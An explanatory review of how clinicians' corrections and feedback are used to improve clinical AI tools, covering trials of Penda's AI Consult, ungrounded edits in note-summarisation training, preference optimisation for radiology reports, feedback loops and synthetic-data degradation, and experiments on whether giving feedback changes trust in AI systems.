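From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

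In the first month, the reductions had been only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and both could have been due to chance. During that month, Penda used clinicians' feedback to fix the slow responses and adjust the alerts. It also began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Over the study, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other. The improvement can't be credited to feedback alone, because the study can't separate the effect of a better tool from that of persuading people to use it.

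Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which their first attempt triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, but it changed little among clinicians who could not see the alerts.

Some of the apparent improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The physicians judged each visit from its written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer records. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where an unrecorded question looks the same as one nobody asked. The physicians also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

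The tool had no clear effect on patients. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call. Patients' reports can also be a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones.

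A later trial at the same clinics was designed to measure patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures without knowing which officers had used the tool.

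Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Given these results, a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Evidence on decisions was more favourable but uneven. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, officers with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for both their diagnoses and treatment plans. However, the trial found no clear difference in several specific decisions, including whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly and whether officers diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

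Better decisions could easily have gone undetected in the main outcome, because most patients recover either way. If the tool prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits, as in the earlier study, and one such error in 50 led to treatment failure within two weeks, it would have prevented about seven failures among the trial's 4,693 AI-group patients. Each group had around 100 failures, and chance alone can shift a count that size by more than seven. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Later simulations suggested that detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

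Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how a clinical officer named Njeri referred an infant with an unusual heart sound to a specialist after the tool checked her work. The specialist confirmed a heart defect that Njeri said she would otherwise have missed. A delay in finding such a defect might not cause measurable harm for months.

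Officers also often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered officers' decisions to follow it or not justified in only 284 cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain its limited effects. If Penda had retrained the model to raise only the alerts that officers acted on, the model would have learned to withhold much sound advice.

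## When do expert corrections teach the model the wrong thing?

A model can learn the wrong thing from experts' mistakes, such as when Penda's officers ignored sound advice. Correct edits can also mislead it, as with the potassium result that the laboratory phoned in.

### Edits that go beyond the notes

Jeong and colleagues call an edit grounded if the information the model received supports it, and ungrounded if it does not. Ungrounded edits teach a model to invent information. Suppose 100 patients have similar notes, and physicians add a phoned-in potassium result to 60 of their summaries. Nothing in the notes distinguishes those 60 patients from the other 40 or indicates their results. In training, the model can do no better than give the potassium sentence a 60% probability and favour the values physicians write most often. If it then always picks the most probable next word, as the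 models in the study did, it will write a normal-looking potassium result for every patient with similar notes.

The team's estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit is rough. A language model flagged 57% of the 30,000 notes. One of the researchers checked 20 notes and found the flag was right for 80% of them, and 57% × 80% gives 45.6%. With only 20 notes, the 95% confidence interval for that 80% runs from about 58% to 92%, which puts the overall figure between 33% and 52%. The calculation also leaves out any ungrounded edits that the language model missed. The notes came from more than 50 specialties, but the team looked only at the section where clinicians give their assessment and plan. Other sections may contain fewer ungrounded edits.

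The real edits are proprietary, so the training experiment used simulated edits based on 5,821 hospital stays from a public collection of records. Three small open models drafted a summary of each stay from the earlier notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts, first to match the facts in the summary a clinician had written at the time, and then to match that clinician's style. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and considered all of them reasonable.

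After training on the edited drafts, all three models agreed more closely with clinicians but were rated less factually accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B's score for overlap in medical terms, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while its rating for factual accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94. The accuracy rating fell from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma-3-4B. A developer who tracked only agreement with clinicians would have seen a clear improvement in all three models and missed the drop in accuracy.

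To repair the damage, the team had GPT-5.5 split each revision into its smallest separate changes, compare each change with the notes and undo the ungrounded ones. With Qwen, the researchers also tried undoing only some of them:

| Ungrounded edits removed before training | Agreement with clinicians' summaries (0–1) | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.25 | 90% | 3.39 |
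| None | 0.38 | 75% | 1.94 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 78% | 2.21 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 81% | 2.40 |
| 75% | 0.38 | 83% | 2.72 |
| All | 0.37 | 88% | 3.32 |

The ungrounded edits caused most of the harm. They barely improved agreement with the comparison summaries, partly because the researchers had removed unsupported claims from those summaries, so a model could earn little credit for writing such claims.

Factual support fell in all three models when the team trained them on summaries that clinicians had written from scratch, so editing itself was not the cause. Clinicians know things about their patients that are not in the notes, and any text they write may include some of this knowledge.

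Nurse practitioners also compared drafts for ten hospital stays without knowing which model had written them. In eight of the ten, they judged the original model's draft better supported by the notes than the draft from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did better than the original in three stays, about the same in six and worse in one. In this small sample, filtering mostly kept training from making the drafts worse.

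The filter makes many mistakes. Its judgements about whether the notes supported an edit matched clinicians' in 75–80% of cases, though the clinicians themselves were unanimous on only about 64% of the claims they checked. The filter may also have had an advantage because GPT-5.5 had written the edits it was judging. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.85.

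Five of the six authors are affiliated with Abridge, which sells AI note-drafting software and helps fund the sixth author's laboratory. Abridge has an interest in showing that vendors can turn clinicians' edits into useful training data. The finding that raw edits do harm is less convenient for the company, but outsiders cannot check the 45% estimate against the original notes.

### One clinician's habit becomes a rule

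Even grounded edits can mislead a model if they reflect one person's taste. Suppose 20 physicians use the same drafting tool. One always changes paragraphs to bullet points, while the other 19 like paragraphs and leave them alone. If the developers train only on the passages that someone changed, every formatting edit in their data will turn paragraphs into bullet points. The model will learn a preference for bullet points that 95% of its users don't share.

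Developers can reduce this problem by counting untouched passages as weak evidence for the original and by limiting how much of the training data comes from any one person. They can also ask several experts to edit the same sample of drafts to see directly which changes most of them would make.

Jeong and colleagues tried to automate that last judgement. Their filter labelled each edit "global", meaning most clinicians would make it, or "personal". The labels matched nurse practitioners' in only 13 of 25 cases, about the rate expected by chance. The nurse practitioners themselves were unanimous on 16 of the 25. When the team removed the "personal" edits as well as the ungrounded ones, the notes supported Qwen's and Llama's summaries slightly better, but the summaries matched clinicians' less closely. Qwen's also shrank from an average of 220 words to 177. Some of the discarded "personal"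 edits had evidently been useful.

Experts also disagree with themselves, as the Novartis chemists sometimes did when they saw the same pair of molecules twice. Developers can show each expert some cases twice to find out whose answers are consistent enough to train on.

Clear instructions should also help. In the study *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, three senior retina specialists outlined lesions in photographs of the eye. The researchers gave them no guidance on how precise to be or how far to zoom in, because they wanted to see the full range of variation, and acknowledged that guidelines might have reduced it. A team collecting training labels usually wants less variation, and can agree on guidelines before anyone starts drawing.

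### Learning the style of good answers

Models can also learn what preferred answers look like without learning why experts preferred them. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* tested for this by comparing three models that started out the same but received different preference training. All three scored the same chest X-ray reports, and the researchers recorded which model's training had most raised the probability of each report's medical words. If the methods were equally good at this, each would come first on about a third of the reports.

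The model trained by direct preference optimization did best on only 14% of correct reports, compared with 27% for MMedPO, which gives more weight to clinically important pairs, and 59% for FIRE-MPO, the study's own method. The order was reversed for non-medical words.

FIRE-MPO builds its preference pairs from the model's own answers. If an answer contains a clinical error, only the wrong phrase changes, for example from "right lung" to "left lung". If the answer is correct, the developers plant a plausible error in a copy of it. Either way, the two answers have the same style and nearly the same length, so the model can't use shorter sentences to tell them apart, and training rewards only the words that differ.

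Each pair also appears a second time, with visual noise hiding the relevant part of the image and the preference reversed. This is meant to discourage the model from guessing the right answer when it can't see the evidence. The method seems crude, since the preferred answer is now wrong for that patient. A better preferred answer would be "The image is too unclear to tell."

The researchers evaluated the reports with the Green score, an automatic measure of clinical accuracy. The medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B scored 71.6 before training, 71.7 after ordinary direct preference optimization and 80.7 after FIRE-MPO. The corresponding scores for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B were 72.2, 71.1 and 76.2. Direct preference optimization barely changed the accuracy of either model's reports.

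Rewarding only a few words can also lower a model's scores. FIRE-MPO includes a penalty that keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of the starting model. Without this penalty, the Green score fell by 22 points. Mask-DPO, an earlier method that also rewards only selected words, lowered HuatuoGPT-Vision's score to 58.4, although it helped the other model.

A physician who corrects one drug name in a draft creates, without extra work, almost exactly the kind of pair FIRE-MPO needs. If she also switches the draft to bullet points, the developers should undo that change before using the pair.

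### The model's errors return as labels

Errors that experts leave in a model's draft can become labels for the next round of training. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far suggestions shift people's answers. They asked 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy, and showed only some of them labels suggested by a language model.

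The language model's suggestions made the workers more confident but not faster. The workers adopted many of the suggestions, which significantly changed the mix of labels. When the team graded the model against these labels, it appeared significantly more accurate than it did against labels made without suggestions. The workers weren't clinicians, and many excerpts had more than one reasonable label. A radiologist outlining a tumour has a firmer standard to work from, so the effect may well be smaller there.

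Simple arithmetic shows what could happen over many feedback rounds. Suppose that a model trained on perfect labels would miss 5% of the findings on a set of scans. Experts correct its drafts and notice a share c of the missed findings. They overlook the rest, which enter the next training set as normal tissue, so the next model learns to miss those findings as well as making its own 5% of fresh misses:

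next miss rate = 5% + (1 − c) × current miss rate

If c stays the same, the miss rate settles at 5% / c.

| Share of misses that experts notice (c) | Findings the model really misses | Findings experts add to its drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |

Developers who score the model against the corrected drafts see only the last column. A model that misses a quarter of all findings looks the same to them as one that misses a twentieth. In practice, c is probably lowest for subtle findings, so the extra misses would be concentrated among those.

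To measure the real miss rate, developers need some cases that experts have labelled without seeing the model's output. The team in *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography* first evaluated its model against outlines that experts had made by correcting the model's own. During revision of the paper, the team relabelled those results as a test of AI-assisted work. Two clinicians then outlined 18 cases on unmarked images, without seeing the model's predictions or each other's outlines. The sample was small, and clinical investigators chose the cases, not at random, but the comparison no longer counted the model's errors as correct when experts had failed to fix them.

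Blank-image labelling is expensive, so some projects add other safeguards. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a system that finds signs of diabetic eye disease and always shows clinicians its labels first. The developers made wrong labels quick to delete and required two clinicians to review flagged cases. They acknowledge that clinicians may still accept the system's confident errors, and recommend measuring how often this happens (1 − c in the formula above), especially for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are easy to overlook.

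AI-assisted labels are not always worse for training. In *Semi-supervised Label Generation for 3D Multi-modal MRI Bone Tumor Segmentation*, three experts compared outlines from a model trained on experts' labels and a model trained on AI-assisted labels, without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the outline from the model trained on AI-assisted labels in 37 of 60 cases, a margin that could be due to chance but gives no sign of harm. AI drafts may make labels more consistent from case to case, which can make them easier for a model to learn from. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to label their test cases from scratch than to label every training case that way.

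### What happens when nobody corrects the drafts

If experts notice none of the model's misses, c is zero and the miss rate in the formula rises every round. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated this worst case in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a model on real chest X-ray reports, had it write new reports for the same images, and used those reports to train the next version. Each version started from the same pretrained model, so errors could pass from one to the next only through the reports.

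After four rounds, the reports used 94 different words, down from 8,186. The rate of false reassurance, in which a report listed no acute findings although the image showed a serious problem, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The paper also says that the last model found a collapsed lung in 95% of images and classified 95% of images as normal, which is hard to reconcile.

In a separate test, two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They had to change 57% of the text from a model trained on real summaries, and 88% after two or three further rounds of training on AI-written summaries.

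The team tried three remedies. Generating more AI-written text did not stop the decline. Mixing in real reports slowed it, and a higher proportion of real reports slowed it more. Selecting the better AI-written reports also helped, but only modestly when a quarter of the reports were real. In that test, the last model used 93 different words with selection and 43 without, while the original model had used about 3,600. Hospitals review drafts, so the simulation doesn't predict what will happen to their records. But it shows that developers need to know which parts of a record a model wrote, so that they can limit how much of that text goes back into training.

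### When treatment hides the risk

Clinicians can also teach a model the wrong thing by acting on its predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond to a warning by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, which keep the patient's blood pressure from falling too low, so the prediction looks like a false alarm.

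Suppose that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of low blood pressure without treatment, and that treatment after a warning halves the risk. Only 20 develop it. If developers retrain the model on these results, it will learn that such patients have a 20% risk. The warning threshold is 30%, so the new version gives no warning for the next 100 such patients. Nobody treats them early, and 40 develop low blood pressure.

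A model's predictions of death can also be self-fulfilling, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains. If a high predicted risk leads a team to treat a patient less intensively, the patient becomes more likely to die, and the death then appears to confirm the prediction.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) showed that replacing a score that already guides treatment can make the new score's risk estimates inaccurate. Scotland has faced this problem with SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* acknowledges that SPARRA's fourth version was built while family doctors could already see scores from the third and might have been acting on them. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022)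 warned that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers take steps to prevent it.

The remedies are less settled than those for anchoring. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests leaving out outcomes that treatment may have changed. But treated patients are often those at highest risk, so leaving them out removes many of the cases most useful for training. Another option is to run the model in silent mode, where it makes predictions that clinicians can't see. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform that does this before a model goes into use, and again if its performance later slips. Silent mode produces cleaner data, but patients go without warnings that might have helped them. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled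 tools* lists this problem among those that still need new methods.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Developers often show experts what a model has found in its training data before asking for their opinion. If a chance pattern in the data influences an expert's answer, and the system treats that answer as new evidence, the system counts the pattern twice.

In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) tested this with 48 students and researchers, who judged which of 70 words and phrases would help predict the star ratings in reviews of kitchen products. The model had only 500 reviews to learn from and 824 words and phrases to consider, so it was bound to find some patterns due to chance. Participants answered with sliders, which started at zero for one group and at the model's own estimate for the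 other.

The team then tried to work out what people in the second group knew before they saw the estimate. It assumed that they had combined their own knowledge with the estimate according to Bayes' theorem. Under that assumption, dividing by the model's odds leaves the person's own contribution:

odds from the person's own knowledge = odds the person gave / odds the model showed

For example, the model gave the phrase "buy this" a 70% chance of being useful, and people who saw this estimate answered 77% on average. The odds are 3.35 (0.77/0.23) for the answer and 2.33 (0.70/0.30) for the estimate. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.43, or a probability of 59%. A system that treated the 77% as independent evidence would multiply the two odds and get 89%. Under the team's assumption, the right answer is 77%, because the participants had already taken the estimate into account.

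The model's average squared error on new reviews was 1.835 without any feedback, 1.744 when it used the answers as given and 1.705 after the correction. The correction increased the benefit of feedback by about 40% and improved predictions for all 22 people in the group. Feedback from people whose sliders started at zero gave an error of 1.749, so hiding the estimates was no better than showing them, possibly because zero also acted as an anchor.

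The method depends on people reasoning roughly as the formula assumes. If an expert ignores the model's estimate of 70% and independently arrives at 70%, the formula implies that she knew nothing. It is simpler to record her opinion before she sees the model's estimate, which also protects against anchoring on a draft.

Looking at test results can cause the same problem. Daee and colleagues point out that if people adjust a model in response to its validation results, the validation data effectively become more training data. The HACHI teams ran this risk by looking at their test results after every round.

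### Deciding where a correction belongs

A developer can use the following checks to decide whether a correction should go into the training data, one user's personal settings or neither. They apply to each change separately, since one edited summary may contain several kinds of correction.

1. Does the information the model received support the change? The stopped blood thinner passes, because a progress note records it. The phoned-in potassium result fails, so it belongs in the patient's record but in neither the training data nor the settings. If physicians keep adding such results, the developers should connect the model to the laboratory system.
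2. Would most qualified colleagues make the same change? If they would differ only about presentation, as with bullet points, the change belongs in that physician's settings. If they would differ about a clinical matter, such as whether to write "pneumonia" or "possible pneumonia", it belongs in neither until a panel has settled the question. A preference for shorter summaries needs particular care, because a setting that shortens them could also remove a stopped drug.
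3. Did the expert judge the case independently of the model? If she changed a line, she evidently disagreed with it. If she left it alone, she may have agreed or may not have read it, so the developers shouldn't treat it as a confirmed label unless someone has checked it without seeing the draft.
4. Did anyone act on the model's prediction before the outcome was known? If a warning led to treatment and the patient stayed well, the case should not enter the training data as a false alarm.

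A change that passes every applicable check can go into the training data. The PACS-AI platform already records much of what a developer would need for this. Clinicians can agree or disagree with an output, correct the label, give a reason for uncertainty, report a poor image and note what they did next. The platform also logs the input, the model version and how the clinician interacted with the result.

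When it is unclear whether the notes support an edit, the results for Qwen suggest that it is safer to leave the edit out. Removing all the edits that the filter flagged as ungrounded barely changed the model's agreement with clinicians, even though the filter was wrong about a fifth of the time. Keeping them cut the model's accuracy rating by more than a third.

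## Does giving feedback make people trust an AI system more?

Correcting an AI system may also change how much a person trusts it. A physician who spends months fixing a system's drafts might trust it more because she has helped to shape it, or less because she has seen its mistakes.

The evidence on whether giving feedback increases trust is mixed. Asking people to correct a system's errors lowered their trust in one experiment, raised it in another and made no measurable difference in several more. People are clearly more willing to use a system when they can change its output. Most of the participants were members of the public who used a system for less than half an hour, and the systems never learned from their corrections during that time.

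### People prefer algorithms they can adjust

After people see an algorithm make a mistake, they often go back to their own judgement, even if the algorithm is more accurate. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies of whether letting people modify an algorithm's forecasts reduces it. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own or those of an imperfect algorithm. They chose the algorithm much more often when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The amount they were allowed to change the forecasts made little difference. In the third study, people who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the algorithm was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

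Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people and a new task, predicting hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time. Participants could use a model with an average error of about 80 bikes. One group had to accept the model's predictions unchanged or do without them, and 51% chose to use the model. Another group could change each prediction by up to 50 bikes, and 74% chose to use it. This comparison covers only 180 people, because a third group could change the predictions freely and did not choose whether to use the model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 9 to 37 percentage points.

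The average error was 128 bikes in the group that could not change the predictions, 110 in the group with the 50-bike limit and 100 in the group with no limit. Allowing changes seems to have helped mainly because it led more people to use the model, since most of their changes made its predictions worse. Of the participants who were shown how the model weighed each factor, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who were not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

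People may choose an adjustable model without trusting it more, because they can change whatever looks wrong. A physician, for example, can use a drafting tool she distrusts because she will edit every draft before signing it. But this doesn't fully explain the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people's opinion of the algorithm also rose.

A more important limit is that the participants changed only the forecast in front of them. Their changes did not retrain the algorithm, so the task was closer to sign-off. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared control over a model's output with control over how it is trained. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced their aversion, but letting them choose which factors the model used did not. Control over both output and training reduced aversion no more than control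 over either one. The study only partly reproduced the original effect of control over output.

Business forecasters may respond similarly. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites older research in which people who could choose a model or its settings were more satisfied and made fewer changes to its forecasts. But choosing a model once takes a few seconds and doesn't involve looking at its errors, so these results are weak evidence about how someone who corrects hundreds of drafts would respond.

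### The value of being heard

Research on human decision-makers offers another reason to expect feedback to build trust. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) summarises two studies from the 1990s. In one, team members trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input, and were more confident that the team had made the right decision. The other found a similar effect for decision-making procedures that let people have a say. In both, people who gave their views and were ignored became less trusting. If people react to software the same way, giving feedback should raise their trust only when they can see that it had an effect.

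Seven studies by Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) provide some evidence that consumers tend to avoid advice from algorithms because they assume that an algorithm, unlike a person, can't learn from its mistakes. Emphasising that an algorithm can learn made people more willing to use it.

Clinicians also say they want to give feedback. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand. The radiologists had used AI on chest X-rays for about four years and used it every day. According to the study, they considered a way to report errors a "must-have". Repeated false alarms particularly bothered them, such as when the system mistook a nipple shadow or an electrode lead for disease. "If the AI keeps misreading the same obvious things, it feels unreliable,"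 one said. The AI experts wanted feedback more detailed than "right" or "wrong", but warned that busy doctors would not use a feedback tool that added clicks.

The interviews are good evidence that radiologists want to report errors, but they did not measure whether reporting them increases trust. The interviewers asked about feedback mechanisms, so the radiologists might not have raised the subject themselves. Of the 266 quotations that the researchers sorted by topic, only 14 were about feedback, the fewest of any topic.

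The reasons people gave were mostly about fixing the system. One of the AI experts said, "Feedback is a must; otherwise, errors persist." If a radiologist trusts the system more because it has stopped misreading nipple shadows, that trust comes from the improvement, and a colleague who never reported an error should also trust it more. To find out whether reporting errors itself affects trust, researchers have to compare people who give feedback with people who use the same system without giving any.

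High trust scores for interactive tools also don't show whether giving feedback increases trust. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics gave a tool an average trust score of 5.18 out of 7. They liked being able to check its predictions against clinical evidence. The paper argues that this lets clinicians separate their confidence from the model's raw accuracy. That would be useful if it helped them judge each case on its merits, but dangerous if they merely found the display convincing.

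### Correcting errors can lower trust

Honeycutt and colleagues made the comparison directly in a 2020 experiment. They asked 153 online workers to review 90 photographs, in three rounds of 30, and told them that an AI system had drawn a box around every human face. In fact, the researchers had prepared the boxes themselves and planted errors in 18 of the images. Some boxes surrounded things that were not faces, and some faces had no box.

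One group only marked each image as right or wrong. The other group also had to fix the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and added a 45-second pause to make the claim believable.

The team also varied how the system's accuracy appeared to change. For some participants it rose from 70% to 80% and then 90%, while for others it fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%. Based on the research on human teams, the researchers expected people who corrected the system and saw it improve to trust it more than people who gave no corrections.

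The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, and there was no sign that this depended on whether the system improved. The trust score was each participant's average agreement with three statements, such as "The system performs reliably." The effect was modest, and the difference between the two groups accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores.

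Participants who saw accuracy rise said that the system had improved. They were also more likely than those who saw constant accuracy to believe that it had used their corrections properly. But neither impression led to a detectable increase in trust.

Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that participants remembered the system's errors more easily because they had to fix them, which took more time and attention than confirming a correct image. A physician might likewise remember the one line of a draft that took two minutes to repair better than the 19 correct lines they glanced over. The participants may also have resented the extra work. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether the drop came from making corrections or from hearing that the system would learn from them, because the same people did both.

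### The follow-up found less than its abstract claims

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, tried to separate the effect of correcting the system from the effect of being told it would learn. They added two groups to the face experiment. One group fixed the boxes but was told that researchers would use their answers only for quality control. The other only marked images as right or wrong but was told that the system would learn from this. Because the team combined these groups with two from 2020, for a total of 107 people, the result is not an independent replication.

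The paper also reports two new experiments, the first with online workers and the second with computer science students. In both, a model sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and displayed the five words that had most influenced each decision. The researchers had deliberately made the model treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of a history book. One group of participants gave no feedback, another corrected the subject, and a third corrected the subject and also chose a better list of words.

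According to the abstract, giving feedback on matters of fact lowered trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. The results of the new analysis are weaker. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% in all three experiments, so the claim about improvement can only come from the 2020 study.

| Experiment | Effect of giving feedback on trust | Effect on perceived accuracy | How accuracy seemed to change |
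|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 107 people | Not significant | Borderline, not significant | Fell |
| Textbook passages, 144 online workers | Not significant | Not significant | Rose |
| Textbook passages, 94 students | Not significant | Not significant | Rose |

In the face experiment, the groups differed significantly on only one measure. People who fixed boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse than did people who only marked images as right or wrong. This result barely met the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The p-value for perceived accuracy was just above the threshold, reported as 0.050 although the test statistic implies about 0.057. The evidence for the two effects is about equally weak.

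The experiment found no effect on trust, which makes the 2020 result less certain, especially since half of the groups were the same in both studies. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because with 107 people the experiment had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

Telling people that the system was learning made no detectable difference to how much they trusted it or how accurate they thought it was. This seems to conflict with Reich and colleagues' findings, but the people who were told the system would learn were not fully convinced. On average, they rated their agreement that it used their feedback correctly at 4.7 out of 7, only slightly above neutral.

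The findings on perceived change are more useful to developers. The system stayed the same in all three experiments, but in both text experiments every group thought it was improving, including people who had no reason to expect updates. In the face experiment, people thought it was getting worse.

Part of the apparent improvement in the first text experiment may have come from the order of the passages, which was the same for everyone. When the researchers varied the order in the second experiment, the effect was much smaller but didn't disappear. Because people can see progress or decline where there is none, a developer who hears from clinicians that the latest version "seems better" should check it on a held-out reference set before believing them.

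### Explanations without a way to respond

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports a case in which feedback raised trust. In each of two experiments, 180 online workers reviewed a model's attempts to sort 20 emails into hockey and baseball. In the first experiment, the model was about 76% accurate in general and got five of the 20 emails wrong. In the second, it was about 94% accurate and got two wrong.

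Half of the participants saw an explanation listing the three words that had influenced the model most. Some participants could not give feedback, some could confirm or correct the model's label, and some could name three words that it should use to recognise the right sport. The researchers said that the model would learn from this feedback after the last email.

With the weaker model, both kinds of feedback raised trust, while explanations lowered it. The explanations often showed that the model was relying on words that had little to do with either sport. Participants' expected frustration followed the same pattern. This table shows the percentage who agreed that they would feel frustrated using the weaker model to sort their boss's email. Each percentage is based on about 30 people.

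| | No feedback | Corrected labels | Named useful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Participants were most frustrated when they saw the model's poor reasoning and couldn't respond. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend that developers of similar systems offer explanations together with a way to give feedback. But the experiment gives no clear sign that explanations did more harm when people couldn't respond. Explanations increased frustration, feedback reduced it, and the two effects seem to have added up. In their comments, participants complained mainly about the model's quality, not about being unable to correct it.

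With the better model, feedback had no clear overall effect on trust. The only significant difference between individual groups was that people who had to name useful words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who had neither the task nor an explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may dislike giving detailed feedback if they can't see why the model needs it.

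Giving feedback therefore raised trust in the weaker model, and in one case lowered trust in the better one. Some of the extra trust in the weaker model was reasonable, because participants thought it would soon learn from their feedback. When the researchers later retrained it on each person's feedback, its average accuracy rose to 84% with corrected labels and 86% with suggested words. The better model gained only about one percentage point.

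But many people expected improvement without any reason. Of those who had given the weaker model feedback, 82% thought it would now correctly sort an email it had previously got wrong, compared with 53% of those who had given none. This seems to conflict with the finding by Reich and colleagues that people assume algorithms can't learn. One participant in the second experiment wrote that the machine "gains consciousness" as it gathers experience. Developers who collect corrections but retrain only once a year, or never, should say so, because their users may be trusting the model on the basis of improvements that haven't happened.

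### Does the type of correction matter?

Honeycutt and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for these conflicting results. Correcting a plain error, such as a missing box around a face, reminds people that the system is faulty. Having a say in a matter of judgement, such as which words best indicate the subject of a passage, gives them a sense of control. The paper cites a study of a system that recommends academic articles, in which people who could adjust its settings found the same recommendations more relevant. On this account, a physician would lose trust when she adds a blood thinner that a draft left out, but not when she tells the system to use bullet points.

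This is plausible, but no experiment varied only how subjective the correction was. The face and text tasks also differed in how much effort a correction required, whether people saw an explanation, and which groups the researchers compared. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for subjectivity and that the explanations may have contributed.

Two results also count against the idea. In the text experiments, one group mainly corrected whether a passage was about history or computer science, a matter of fact, and trusted the model no less than people who gave no feedback. Whether an email is about hockey or baseball is also a matter of fact, yet correcting the weaker model's labels raised trust in it.

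Effort might explain these results better. Clicking on the right label takes a second, while redrawing a box takes longer and may make the error easier to remember. People may also trust a model more when they hope it will improve, and less once they have seen how it performs. The people sorting emails rated their trust after hearing that the model would learn from them but before they could see whether it had, while the people reviewing faces had already seen three rounds. However, those who saw the face system improve trusted it no more than the others, so disappointment can't be the whole explanation.

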